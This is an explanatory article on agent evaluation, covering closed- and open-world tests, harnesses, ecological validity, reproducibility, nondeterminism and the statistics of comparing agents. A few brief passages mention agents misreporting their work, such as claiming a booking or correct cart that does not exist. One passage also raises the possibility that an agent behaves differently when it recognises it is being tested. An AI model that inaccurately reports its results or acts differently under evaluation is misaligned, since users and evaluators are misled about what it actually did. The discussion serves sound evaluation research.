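# Closed-world and open-world evaluation of interactive agents

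## What are closed-world and open-world tests of an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly observing an environment and acting on it. For example, it may read a web page, click a button and read the page that comes back. Researchers test agents in two kinds of environment. In a closed-world evaluation, the evaluator has written or frozen the environment and can reset it to the same state before every run. In an open-world evaluation, the agent works in an environment that the evaluator neither wrote nor controls, such as a live website, where the owner may redesign a page at any time and a wrong click may affect other people.

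The distinction mattered less for earlier language models because evaluators mostly tested them with single questions, such as multiple-choice questions, which stay the same wherever the model is tested. An agent's test depends on the environment where it runs and on what the agent does during the test.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a dentist's appointment after 4 p.m. on Tuesday. The task is that instruction together with a criterion of success. The environment is everything the agent acts on: the clinic's booking site, its calendar and, if the site is live, the clinic's staff and other patients. The model only produces text, so a layer of software around it, called the harness, shows it the page, keeps a memory of earlier steps and turns its output into clicks and keystrokes. A grader (a script, a person or another language model) then decides whether the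 agent did the task.

A grader can check an agent's transcript or its outcome. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript as the record of the run and the outcome as the state of the environment at the end. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Likewise, the dentist task succeeds only if the appointment is in the clinic's calendar.

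The resulting score depends on both the model and the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software-engineering tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. A comparison of an agent's scores on a copy of a website and on the live site therefore has to use the same harness for both, or it may mostly measure the difference between harnesses.

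Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the loop of observation and action as a formula. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $e_t$ and emits a signal, here the current page. The harness converts the page into something the model can read, the model proposes a next step, and the harness executes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state:

$$e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$$

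$T$ gives the probability of each possible next state. This probability depends partly on the agent's action $a_t$, so the agent's choices help determine every page it is tested on after the first. An early mistake therefore changes all the later pages.

In one task from *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test on live websites, three models had to create the same poll on Doodle, with four possible meeting times. Qwen 3.5 switched the calendar to its month view, entered the times, signed up and submitted the poll. GPT-5.4 tried to operate the calendar with its own JavaScript and gave up. Gemini 3 Flash sent commands that the harness rejected as malformed on 125 of its 163 turns. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini 3 Flash got past the time grid, so their runs contain no evidence about how they handle sign-up forms.

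The formula also lets us define "closed" and "open" fairly exactly. In a closed test, the evaluator fixes the starting state and the rule $T$, and can restore both. For example, the pipeline of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a function that puts a virtual machine into a deterministic starting state before the agent begins. A test on the clinic's live site is open because the evaluator can't fix or restore either one. $T$ changes whenever the clinic updates its software, and the next state also depends on other patients, one of whom may take the 4:30 slot while the agent is still typing.

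### One appointment, five settings

Evaluators have more than two options, and the appointment shows what changes between them.

In a test on recorded pages, the evaluator saves each page while a person books the appointment, then shows the pages to the agent one at a time. The agent names its next action, and the grader compares it with the person's. Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks from 137 websites, works this way. The test is inexpensive, identical for every agent and harmless. But the agent's actions don't affect which page it sees next, so the test is a series of fixed questions. If the agent would have reached the calendar through the "Our dentists" page and the person did not, no recording exists of what comes next, and a good route counts as an error.

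For a **self-hosted copy**, the evaluator builds a working imitation of the booking site, with its own database, on a private machine, as the benchmark WebArena does for several kinds of site. The agent can explore, make mistakes and recover. The grader can check the database for an appointment on Tuesday after 4 p.m., however the agent booked it, and a reset clears the calendar for the next run. The test can't cover anything the builders left out. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual copies lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays. A copy also has no other patients unless someone adds them.

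In a read-only test on the live site, the agent visits the clinic's actual website, with its real layout, delays and defences against automated visitors. To keep the visit harmless, the evaluator has to change the task from "Book an appointment" to "find the first free appointment after 4 p.m. on Tuesday", so the agent no longer enters personal details, fills in the form or commits to a booking. The answer key can also go out of date quickly, since a slot that was free at noon may be gone by one o'clock. WebVoyager, a read-only test on 15 live sites, uses a judge model, which is a language model that decides from the record of a run whether the agent succeeded.

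**The live site with the last request blocked.** ClawBench restores the original task. A person first completes the booking and identifies the terminal request, the message from the browser to the clinic's server that would book the appointment. When the agent later sends a matching request, the test software captures its contents and stops it from reaching the server. Everything before that point happens on the live site. The evaluator can read what the agent tried to submit, which is better evidence than the agent's own account. In one ClawBench food order, the agent said the items in its cart were correct, but its request lacked the required cart number.

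The block worked in all 153 human reference runs, but Zhang and colleagues claim safety only for the request they marked in each task, and they excluded tasks with several irreversible steps in a row. A booking site that holds a slot as soon as a visitor selects it would need care, because the hold comes before the blocked request. Blocking the request also means that the evaluator never sees the server's response. If the clinic would have rejected the insurance number, for example, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent would have noticed and corrected it.

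**A real booking for a real user.** Only this test lets the evaluator see the whole course of the task, including the clinic's confirmation and whether the user is content with the appointment. But each trial takes a slot from a patient, an error may leave somebody with a toothache for another week, and no second agent can attempt the same booking under the same conditions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, accepted similar drawbacks when they had an agent publish an app on Apple's App Store. They rehearsed twice, stopping before submission each time to avoid burdening Apple's review queue, a concern that does not arise when an agent is tested on a copy.

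| Setting | Who controls the environment | Change without the agent | Effect on outsiders | Correct outcomes known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Evaluator | None | None | Yes, one action per page |
| Self-hosted copy | Evaluator | Only what the evaluator programs | None | Usually, as a state of the database |
| Live site, read-only | Clinic | Yes | Slight | Until the calendar changes |
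| Live site, last request blocked | Clinic, apart from one request | Yes | Small, if the evaluator marked the right request | Partly, as a reference booking |
| Real booking | Clinic | Yes | Yes | Rarely in full |

### What "open" bundles together

People who call a test "open" may mean any of five things: the evaluator does not control the environment, the environment changes by itself, the agent has never encountered it before, the test can affect outsiders, or nobody listed the correct outcomes in advance. Four of these tend to become true together as tests go from recorded pages to a real booking, which is why one word seems enough. The agent's familiarity with the environment does not follow this pattern. A clinic's live site may run on booking software that appears on thousands of pages in the model's training data, whereas a copy that an evaluator wrote last week may be new to every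 model.

A fixed game with secret rules is the clearest case of an environment that has some of these properties but not others. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 small text games. Each shows the player a short string of characters and accepts single-character actions. The player has to work out by experiment both how the game behaves and what counts as winning. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. These environments are as closed as any by the test of control, because the researchers wrote every rule, nothing outside the game can interfere, and no outsider can come to harm.

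They then ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same games with a short description of the rules and the winning condition, but no hints on strategy. Its wins rose from 18 of 70 to 69 of 70. The exact figures are rough because most pairings of a model and a game had a single run, and a win in any run counted for Gemini, but a difference of 51 games is far too large for this to explain. The environment was equally controlled in both conditions and only the agent's knowledge differed, so a closed environment can be thoroughly unknown to the agent inside it. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) combines the same two properties in visual puzzles that change only when the agent acts, and it never gives the agent the rules or the objective.

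Conversely, Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent with internet access may look up a solution to its task, in which case a live, uncontrolled environment tests less novelty than a private game would. They use "open-world evaluation" in a narrower sense than the general one, to mean one or a few long, realistic tasks that researchers study through the agent's logs. The openness of the setting is only one of their five dimensions, so some of their examples ran inside a sandbox. "Open-world case study" is a less confusing name for that format.

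Other papers use the terms even more loosely. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) applies "open-world" to large sandbox video games, which are formally specified systems, and *OpenSkill* (2026) calls a method "closed-world" if it retrieves no outside knowledge. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that when agents build such game worlds, an evaluator can still bound, reset and inspect the process, whatever the product is called.

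The oldest of these usages comes from logic. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) contrasted two ways of reading a database. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement is false if it cannot be derived from the database. For example, if an airline's records show no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, then that flight does not connect those cities. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry means only that it is unknown whether the flight connects them. Reiter stressed that the closed-world reading presumes total knowledge of the domain.

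Reiter's distinction concerns what one may infer when a fact is not stated, while the distinction between agent tests concerns who controls the environment. But a grading script that accepts a fixed list of outcomes and fails everything else makes Reiter's closed-world assumption about success, which is right only if the list is complete. An evaluator who controls the whole environment can still fail to anticipate every good way to act in it. Anthropic reports that on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 solved a booking problem by finding a loophole in an airline's policy. The grader marked this as a failure, although Anthropic, judging its own model, thought the customer came out better.

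### The trade-off as a claim

The more evaluators control the environment, the easier a test is to repeat, grade and keep harmless, but the less they learn from it about how an agent performs in real use. Researchers on both sides accept some version of this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues write that ClawBench gives up exact reruns for ecological validity, which is roughly how well a test's conditions represent those to which people apply its result. Yuan and colleagues add the labour of building tests as a third constraint and call the problem a trilemma. They say they have resolved it with automatically generated websites that include simulated pop-ups and delays. If they are right, better-built test environments can remove part of the trade-off. However, these websites simulate only the problems that somebody thought of, and live sites also produce others.

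Either half of the claim could be wrong. Control might provide less repeatability than expected, because a reset restores the clinic's calendar but the model's output still varies from run to run. Realism might also matter less than it seems to. If the same agents do well on the copy and on the live site, by similar margins, an evaluator who uses only the copy loses little. And since the properties of openness can vary independently, an evaluator may be able to give up control over page design and other patients' bookings while keeping control over the single request that could do harm.

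## What is ecological validity, and when does a test need it?

Zhang and colleagues gave up exact reruns in ClawBench for the sake of ecological validity, a term that psychologists have disputed for decades. The term originally named a correlation, but most people now use it to mean that a test resembles real life. Whether a test of an agent needs to resemble real life depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

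### Brunswik's two ideas

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s. He wanted to know how people and animals use what they can sense to judge what they can't. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that he used the term for the correlation between a cue, such as the light reaching the eye, and a property of an object in the environment. For example, a banana's colour has high ecological validity as a cue to its ripeness, while the sticker on its skin has almost none.

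Agents rely on cues too. After submitting a booking form, an agent may take a "thank you" page as a sign that the appointment exists. Let $X$ be 1 if the page appears and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y$ be 1 if the appointment is in the clinic's calendar and 0 if it isn't. The ecological validity of the cue, in Brunswik's sense, is then

$$r_{XY} = \operatorname{corr}(X, Y)$$

This correlation is 1 on a self-hosted copy that shows the page if and only if it has saved the appointment. It will be lower on live sites if some clinics show the page for requests that a receptionist later declines. In that case, an agent that always trusts the page will look more reliable on the copy than it is on live sites.

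Brunswik's other idea, representative design, concerns how to choose the conditions of an experiment. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, describes the "double standard" that Brunswik saw in psychology. Researchers carefully sampled their subjects so that they could draw conclusions about people in general, but they did not sample the situations they put those subjects in. In studies of how well people judge one another's character, they often had 50 to several hundred judges assess a single person. Because only one person is being judged, such a study can't support a conclusion about how well the judges assess people in general. An evaluator who runs thirty models on one booking site and reports on "web tasks" makes the same mistake.

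Brunswik thought the samples were missing uncertainty, and he tested its effect on rats in an experiment published in 1939. In the mazes of the time, one path always led to food and the other never did. Brunswik argued that an animal's natural environment is rarely so dependable, so he made the reward probabilistic and found a threshold at which uncertainty began to affect learning. The leading learning theorists dismissed the idea.

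Representative design can be done in a laboratory. Researchers have to specify the conditions they want to draw conclusions about and make sure the experiment represents them. Hammond expected this to become easier as simulation improved, since researchers could, for example, replay recorded radar images to weather forecasters. By this standard, a carefully built copy of a booking site might qualify as representative, while a live site that the evaluator picked for convenience might not.

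### How the term became vague

In the 1970s, psychologists began to use "ecological validity" to mean that an experiment resembles everyday life. Hammond complained that Brunswik had used the term for a correlation, and that psychologists were now using it for a loose version of representative design. He also thought the phrase "real world" was empty, because nobody who used it listed the properties an experiment was supposed to share with that world.

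Holleman and colleagues similarly complain that researchers discuss the ecological validity of stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, usually without defining the term. They also recall a dispute between Edward Thorndike and his critic Mills at the end of the 19th century. Thorndike had shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and had found that the cats escaped faster with practice. Mills objected that a cat in a small enclosure can't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had merely called the situations unnatural and had not identified anything in them that was unfit for the purpose.

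Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the context they are interested in. Instead of studying "real-world attention", researchers would study attention while people bake a cake or sit in a waiting room, and find out what the two have in common. Likewise, an evaluator could replace "real-world web use" with "booking appointments on the sites of small clinics, for patients who give a one-sentence instruction". The evaluator needs a specific context like this to judge whether a test has ecological validity in the modern sense, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the test with.

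Clinicians who test patients with brain injuries have made the modern sense measurable. Holleman and colleagues note that these clinicians use "ecological validity" to mean how well a test predicts trouble with daily tasks such as cooking or shopping. This is close to Brunswik's original idea, with the test score as the cue and the patient's daily life as the thing to be judged.

### Other kinds of validity

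Suppose an evaluator reports that agent A books more appointments than agent B on a copy of the clinic's site, and concludes that A's model is better at using websites. Low ecological validity is only one possible problem with this conclusion. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in their textbook on experiments, distinguish internal, construct and external validity, and a test can fail on any of them.

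A comparison of two agents has internal validity if the difference in their scores has the cause the evaluator claims. If agent A had a different model and a better harness than agent B, the evaluator can't attribute its lead to the model.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that the evaluator says it measures. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager, a test that uses live websites, and judged that about 15% of its tasks made little use of an agent's abilities, since a model could often answer from memory or with a simple search. One such task was to give the men's 100-metre world record, and a correct answer is poor evidence that an agent can navigate a website.

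External validity is whether a test's result holds for other agents, sites, tasks or times. For example, agent A may beat agent B on an English-language site and lose to it on a German one.

*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) treats ecological validity as a special case of external validity, concerned with whether a result holds under naturally occurring conditions. Suppose every test instruction gives a date, a time and a dentist's name, while actual patients write "my tooth hurts, get me in soon". Agent A's lead might then persist on a hundred other copies with equally detailed instructions but disappear when patients use the agent.

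### Do everyday settings produce more general results?

The best-known dispute about ecological validity was among psychologists who study memory. In 1978 Ulric Neisser told a conference that a century of laboratory work had produced few discoveries, had ignored the questions that interest ordinary people, and had relied on materials with little counterpart in everyday life, such as lists of unrelated words. He doubted the results would generalize. Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, answered with a parable about chemists who want to study their subject in bakeries because test tubes are unnatural.

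In the argument behind the parable, Banaji and Crowder share Neisser's goal of finding results that hold beyond the study that produced them, but they claim that a lifelike method does not guarantee such results. They point out that a study can have either a lifelike method or general conclusions without the other. This seems right, and few of their opponents needed to deny it.

They next argue, more contentiously, that everyday settings can make results less general because the researcher loses control over other possible causes. Their main example is early research on emotion and memory. Researchers who asked people about real events, such as their Christmas holidays, tended to find that people remembered pleasant events better than unpleasant ones. Researchers who used laboratory material tended to find that people remembered both pleasant and unpleasant material better than neutral material.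 But people may also think back on pleasant holidays more often, and this rehearsal, rather than the pleasantness itself, may explain the first result. If we don't know what caused a result, we have little basis for saying where else to expect it.

Banaji and Crowder concluded that, when researchers have to choose, they should accept artificial methods if the gain in generality is large enough. They also claimed that a decade of research in everyday settings had produced no new principles of memory.

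In *On the demise of everyday memory* (1991), Ceci and Bronfenbrenner objected to the comparison with chemistry because living beings, unlike chemicals, select and change the situations they are in. They also denied that science is the same thing as laboratory work. Others replied that year that the two approaches complement each other, and Endel Tulving thought the debate pointless.

Kvavilashvili and Ellis later reviewed the exchange in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research* and found that Banaji and Crowder had attacked a position hardly anyone held. Neisser had never proposed abandoning experiments. He wanted them to preserve the variables that matter in natural settings. Kvavilashvili and Ellis also thought Banaji and Crowder had been very selective about which everyday research they criticized.

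The same review, however, contains good evidence for Banaji and Crowder's view that artificial methods can yield general results. In 1897 Jost had people learn nonsense syllables with 24 repetitions. They recalled three times as much when he spread the repetitions over twelve days as when he packed them into three. Later researchers found the same advantage of spaced practice with spelling lists in classrooms and with postal workers learning to type postcodes. But we know that Jost's result is general only because researchers tested it in those settings. Kvavilashvili and Ellis therefore ask researchers on both sides to show that their results generalize, since good experimental control doesn't guarantee it either.

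Laboratory and everyday results may also disagree for reasons that have little to do with the setting. Laboratory studies usually found that people do better when they recognize items than when they recall them, and everyday studies often found the opposite. Koriat and Goldsmith noticed that laboratory researchers measured the share of all items a person got right, while everyday researchers measured the share of the person's answers that were right. People could also stay silent when unsure in the recall tests, but usually had to choose an answer in the recognition tests. By varying the scoring and the option to stay silent, Koriat and Goldsmith reproduced the everyday pattern in the laboratory. An evaluator who finds that an agent does worse on a live site than on a copy should first check whether both tests used the same grading rule.

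An evaluator can give an agent a task on a copy of a website, clear the agent's memory, and then give it the same task on the live site. This makes it much easier to check whether a controlled result carries over than it was for memory researchers, because a person who has learned a list can't unlearn it.

### What can happen and how often it happens

Brunswik's critics also objected that many experimenters do not want to generalize from the conditions of their experiment at all. Hammond thought the two sides had reached an impasse on this point. The psychologist Douglas Mook had defended such experimenters in 1983, arguing that they often test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory and make no prediction about life outside it. An artificial experiment can also show that something can occur, even if it rarely does.

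*The Criteria of Sound Research*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives Stanley Milgram's obedience study as an example. Few people will ever face an authority figure who orders them to harm somebody, yet the study helps explain why such things have happened. But if researchers want to know whether violent television makes children more aggressive, the programmes in the study should resemble the ones children watch. An estimate of how often something happens in the world depends even more directly on realistic conditions, because it describes those conditions. Mook's distinction helps with four common claims about agents.

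The claim **"It can do X"** needs only one genuine success, however unusual the conditions, so it doesn't need a representative sample. It does need construct validity, because the agent must have done X rather than found a way around it. Artificial conditions can even strengthen the claim. If an agent can book an appointment without seeing images, it can probably do so with them. But the conditions matter when they are part of X. A success on a copy of a site doesn't show that an agent can book on a live site with pop-ups and defences against automated visitors. Failures are weaker evidence than successes. For example, the harness rejected Gemini 3 Flash's malformed commands in the Doodle task, which doesn't show that the model can't make a poll.

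**"It does X in 60% of users' cases."** This claim needs a representative sample of users' cases, including their wording, their sites and the harness they use. Suppose the cases fall into several kinds. If $w_k$ is the share of users' cases that are of kind $k$, and $p_k$ is the agent's success rate on that kind under the conditions of use, the overall rate is

$$\text{success rate} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

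Suppose agent A succeeds in 90% of simple bookings and 30% of complicated ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a success rate of 60%. If four-fifths of patients' bookings are complicated, the rate for patients is 42%. Moving this test to live sites would make the values of $p_k$ more realistic, but would not correct the shares of simple and complicated bookings.

**"Agent A beats agent B."** Here the evaluator needs representative conditions only in the respects that could change the order. Suppose agent B succeeds in 70% of simple bookings and 50% of complicated ones:

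| Share of bookings that are simple | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 42% | 54% |

The mix of tasks decides which agent wins. If A were better at both kinds, it would win with any mix, so an unrepresentative test could still rank the two correctly, but it might get the size of A's lead badly wrong. In discussing external validity, Shadish and colleagues make a related distinction between effects that keep the same size across settings and effects that keep only the same direction.

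**"It will not do Y."** Suppose Y is spending a user's money without permission. A single case disproves the claim, even in a contrived test. Supporting the claim is much harder, and a sample of ordinary use may not be enough, because the situations that lead to Y may be rare. The evaluator needs to cover the situations where the agent could do Y and might have some reason to, such as a checkout page that adds a paid extra by default. The agent must also behave as it would in use, which is doubtful if it recognizes that it is being tested.

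Even a perfect sample can miss rare failures. If an agent does Y in none of $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate of Y is about $3/n$. After 300 runs without Y, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million bookings. The bound applies only to the conditions the evaluator sampled.

### Why a real website is not enough

De Vries and colleagues brought these concerns to AI before today's web agents existed. They wrote about language user interfaces, systems such as Siri that let people carry out tasks by typing or speaking. They doubted that progress on the large datasets researchers had built to train and test such systems would lead to more useful products.

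De Vries and colleagues propose that researchers first find a group of people who would benefit from a language interface for some task. These people use a simulated system in which a hidden human, the "wizard", carries out their requests. The researchers then train a model on the recorded conversations, have people from the same group use it, and ask how satisfied they are. De Vries and colleagues describe five ways in which existing datasets depart from this procedure, all of which can also occur in a test on a live website: artificial language, artificial tasks, people other than the intended users, scripts that tell users what to ask for, and conversations limited to a single question.

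Two datasets of questions about photographs provide a clear example. VQA contains more than 750,000 questions, and its creators mentioned helping visually impaired people as one possible use. But the questions came from sighted people who were told to stump a "smart robot". When the VizWiz project collected photographs and questions from blind people, the questions were more conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the picture. Many photographs were too poor for anyone to answer the question. Models built for datasets like VQA struggled with VizWiz. VQA's photographs were real too, but that did not make up for collecting questions from the wrong people.

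Tasks can also be unrepresentative. In the MultiWOZ dataset, people followed scripts for booking hotels and restaurants. If their first choice was unavailable, the script supplied an alternative that would work, so a search never took more than two attempts. A traveller might reconsider a restaurant after seeing the train times, but the scripts didn't allow this. An evaluator who gave an agent these scripts on a live booking site would still learn little about how it copes when a user changes their mind.

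It also matters whether the user has a stake in the result. De Vries and colleagues point out that the people who wrote questions for several datasets had no need for the answers. A tester who doesn't need a dentist may accept any appointment that fits the instruction, while a patient with a toothache may ask about the price, refuse to give an insurance number or stop the agent halfway. If the agent books the wrong day, the tester records one more failed run, but the patient may have to pay for the missed appointment and wait another week. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may therefore be good enough for the tester but not for the patient.

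## What makes a result with an agent reproducible?

Even if an evaluator tests an agent on a copy of the clinic's website and resets the calendar before every run, the agent may book the appointment in one run and fail in the next. Whether this matters depends on whether the evaluator wants to repeat a run, reproduce a score or replicate a finding. Repeating a run means starting the same agent from the same state and seeing it take the same steps. Reproducing a score means that another team follows the same procedure on the same tasks and gets the same success rate, within a stated margin of error. Replicating a finding, such as "agent A books better than agent B", means reaching the same conclusion with different tasks, websites or harnesses.

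A score can be reproducible even if no run repeats exactly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency (whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing at the same task) from trajectory consistency (whether it takes similar steps each time). An agent may find the calendar through the "Our dentists" page in one run and through the search box in the next, and succeed both times. The difference would matter mainly to someone who has to audit the agent's steps.

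### Why two runs of the same agent differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so two runs with the same input should produce the same text.

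In practice, a model's answers to the same prompt often differ between runs, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

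The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds its terms. Servers handle many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order, so the answer one user gets depends on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 without the fix. An evaluator who reaches a model through a company's servers can't install the fix.

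The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can make a larger difference. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five fairly small open models on several engines at temperature 0. One model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference engine and 61.9% on another engine, Ollama. This was the largest gap in their main tests, and in 19 of 20 comparisons the engine did not change how the models ranked. Their tests used single questions, but an agent answers many times in one task, so a difference between engines has more chances to affect the result.

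Results also vary with the harness and the computer it runs on. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Anthropic ran agents on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources. Scores under the most and least generous allocations differed by 6 percentage points. Extra resources up to three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious failures, but resources beyond that helped agents solve problems they could not solve before. To reproduce a result, another team therefore needs to know what computing resources the agent had, as well as which model it used.

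On a live site, the environment varies as well. A judge model can also grade the same record differently on two occasions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce variation between runs, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour. One coding agent's average success rate fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0.

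### How a small difference grows

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested several agents, including that one, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by automated tests. On one task, which was to add a function to Django, a framework for building websites, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model's plan was to "search" for the relevant code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other.

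In the first run, the agent then looked inside a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it looked through a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

The model reads its own earlier text and the results of its earlier actions, so after one different word the two runs no longer have the same input, even in a perfectly controlled environment. A single pair of runs can't prove that the 94th token decided the outcome, since the model might have made its mistake later anyway. But runs typically diverged early. For one agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more for this reason. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and an agent with more time also has more chances to recover.

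### How much scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models with two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. In each of the twelve combinations, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. A 2-point improvement based on one run of each agent may therefore be due to chance. At the median level of variation they found, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

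Tests of newer models show a similar range. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, the scores of eight agents had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds. The same agents came first, second and last every time. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that maintain web applications, also repeated some evaluations three times. The grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025 between runs, while the gap between the two models was 0.001. In both tests, only the large differences between agents were reliable.

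Results on single tasks are much less stable than overall scores, so a stable overall score doesn't mean that a user can rely on the agent for a particular task. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent, which passed 15 of 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because lucky and unlucky results largely cancelled out. In a more extreme example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 on the same claim in another.

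An agent's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. One of the agents in the 60,000 runs solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. Other evaluators can't reproduce a score unless they know which of these figures it is.

Live websites do not always increase short-term variation. *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated tests of two models on live sites three times and found standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. The paper attributes the variation mainly to changes on the web because the models ran at temperature 0. This doesn't follow, since the Feynman test shows that a model's output can vary at temperature 0 even without a website. Unless the repeats were spread over months, they also provide little evidence about slower changes to the sites.

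### The error of a score and of a difference

Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its success rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true rate should lie within about two standard errors of the measured one, in the sense of a 95% confidence interval. For two agents that the evaluator tests on separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

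$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of 300 booking tasks and agent B on 55%. The standard errors of these rates are 2.8 and 2.9 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 4.0. The 95% interval for A's 5-point lead runs from about −3 to 13, so the result is only weak evidence that A is better.

If both agents attempted the same 300 tasks, the evaluator can do better by comparing them task by task:

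| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 135 | 45 |
| **A fails** | 30 | 90 |

The 225 tasks on which the agents had the same result contribute nothing to A's lead. The lead comes from the 75 discordant tasks, 45 that only A solved and 30 that only B solved. If $b$ and $c$ are these two numbers, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

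which is about 2.9 points here. Pairing helps because the agents tend to find the same tasks easy or hard, and the comparison removes that shared difficulty. The interval now runs from about −0.6 to 10.6. It is narrower, but it still includes zero, so even 300 paired tasks don't settle a 5-point lead.

Real leaderboards have the same problem. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined all 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified. For 39 of them, either the 95% interval included zero or the gap in scores was below 2 points. After widening the intervals to account for 45 comparisons, Huang could not distinguish the agents in any pair.

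More runs would help with only part of this uncertainty. The variance of a score comes partly from which tasks the evaluator happened to choose and partly from chance in each attempt. If $x$ is the agent's probability of success on a task and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single attempt at that task, then with $K$ attempts per task

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

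Repeating the attempts shrinks the second term but not the first. For example, one of the stronger agents in the 60,000 runs averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula for a single run on 500 tasks gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. A team that reruns the same tasks should expect a difference on the order of 1.1 points, while a team that writes 500 new tasks of the same kind should expect one closer to 2.2. The nine runs needed to detect a 2-point improvement therefore establish it only for those 500 tasks.

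The formulas also assume that the tasks are independent. If the 300 bookings involve only 30 clinics, an agent that can't operate one clinic's calendar will probably fail all ten tasks there. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for which questions shared a passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### When the websites change between runs

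None of these formulas covers drift, which is change in the environment between one run and the next. Suppose the evaluator tests agent A in January and agent B in April, on live sites, and 4% of the tasks have broken in the meantime because clinics closed or removed a service. That is slightly faster than the 12% a year that Yuan and colleagues cite for one set of web tasks. If the broken tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, B's expected score falls from 55% to

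$$0.96 \times 55\% = 52.8\%$$

Drift alone has lowered B's score by 2.2 points, increasing A's lead from 5 points to 7.2. The paired standard error is still about 2.9, so the interval now runs from about 1.4 to 13 and no longer includes zero. The evaluator would report a statistically significant lead even though neither agent had changed. If A had run in April instead of B, drift would have lowered A's score by 2.4 points and cut its lead to 2.6.

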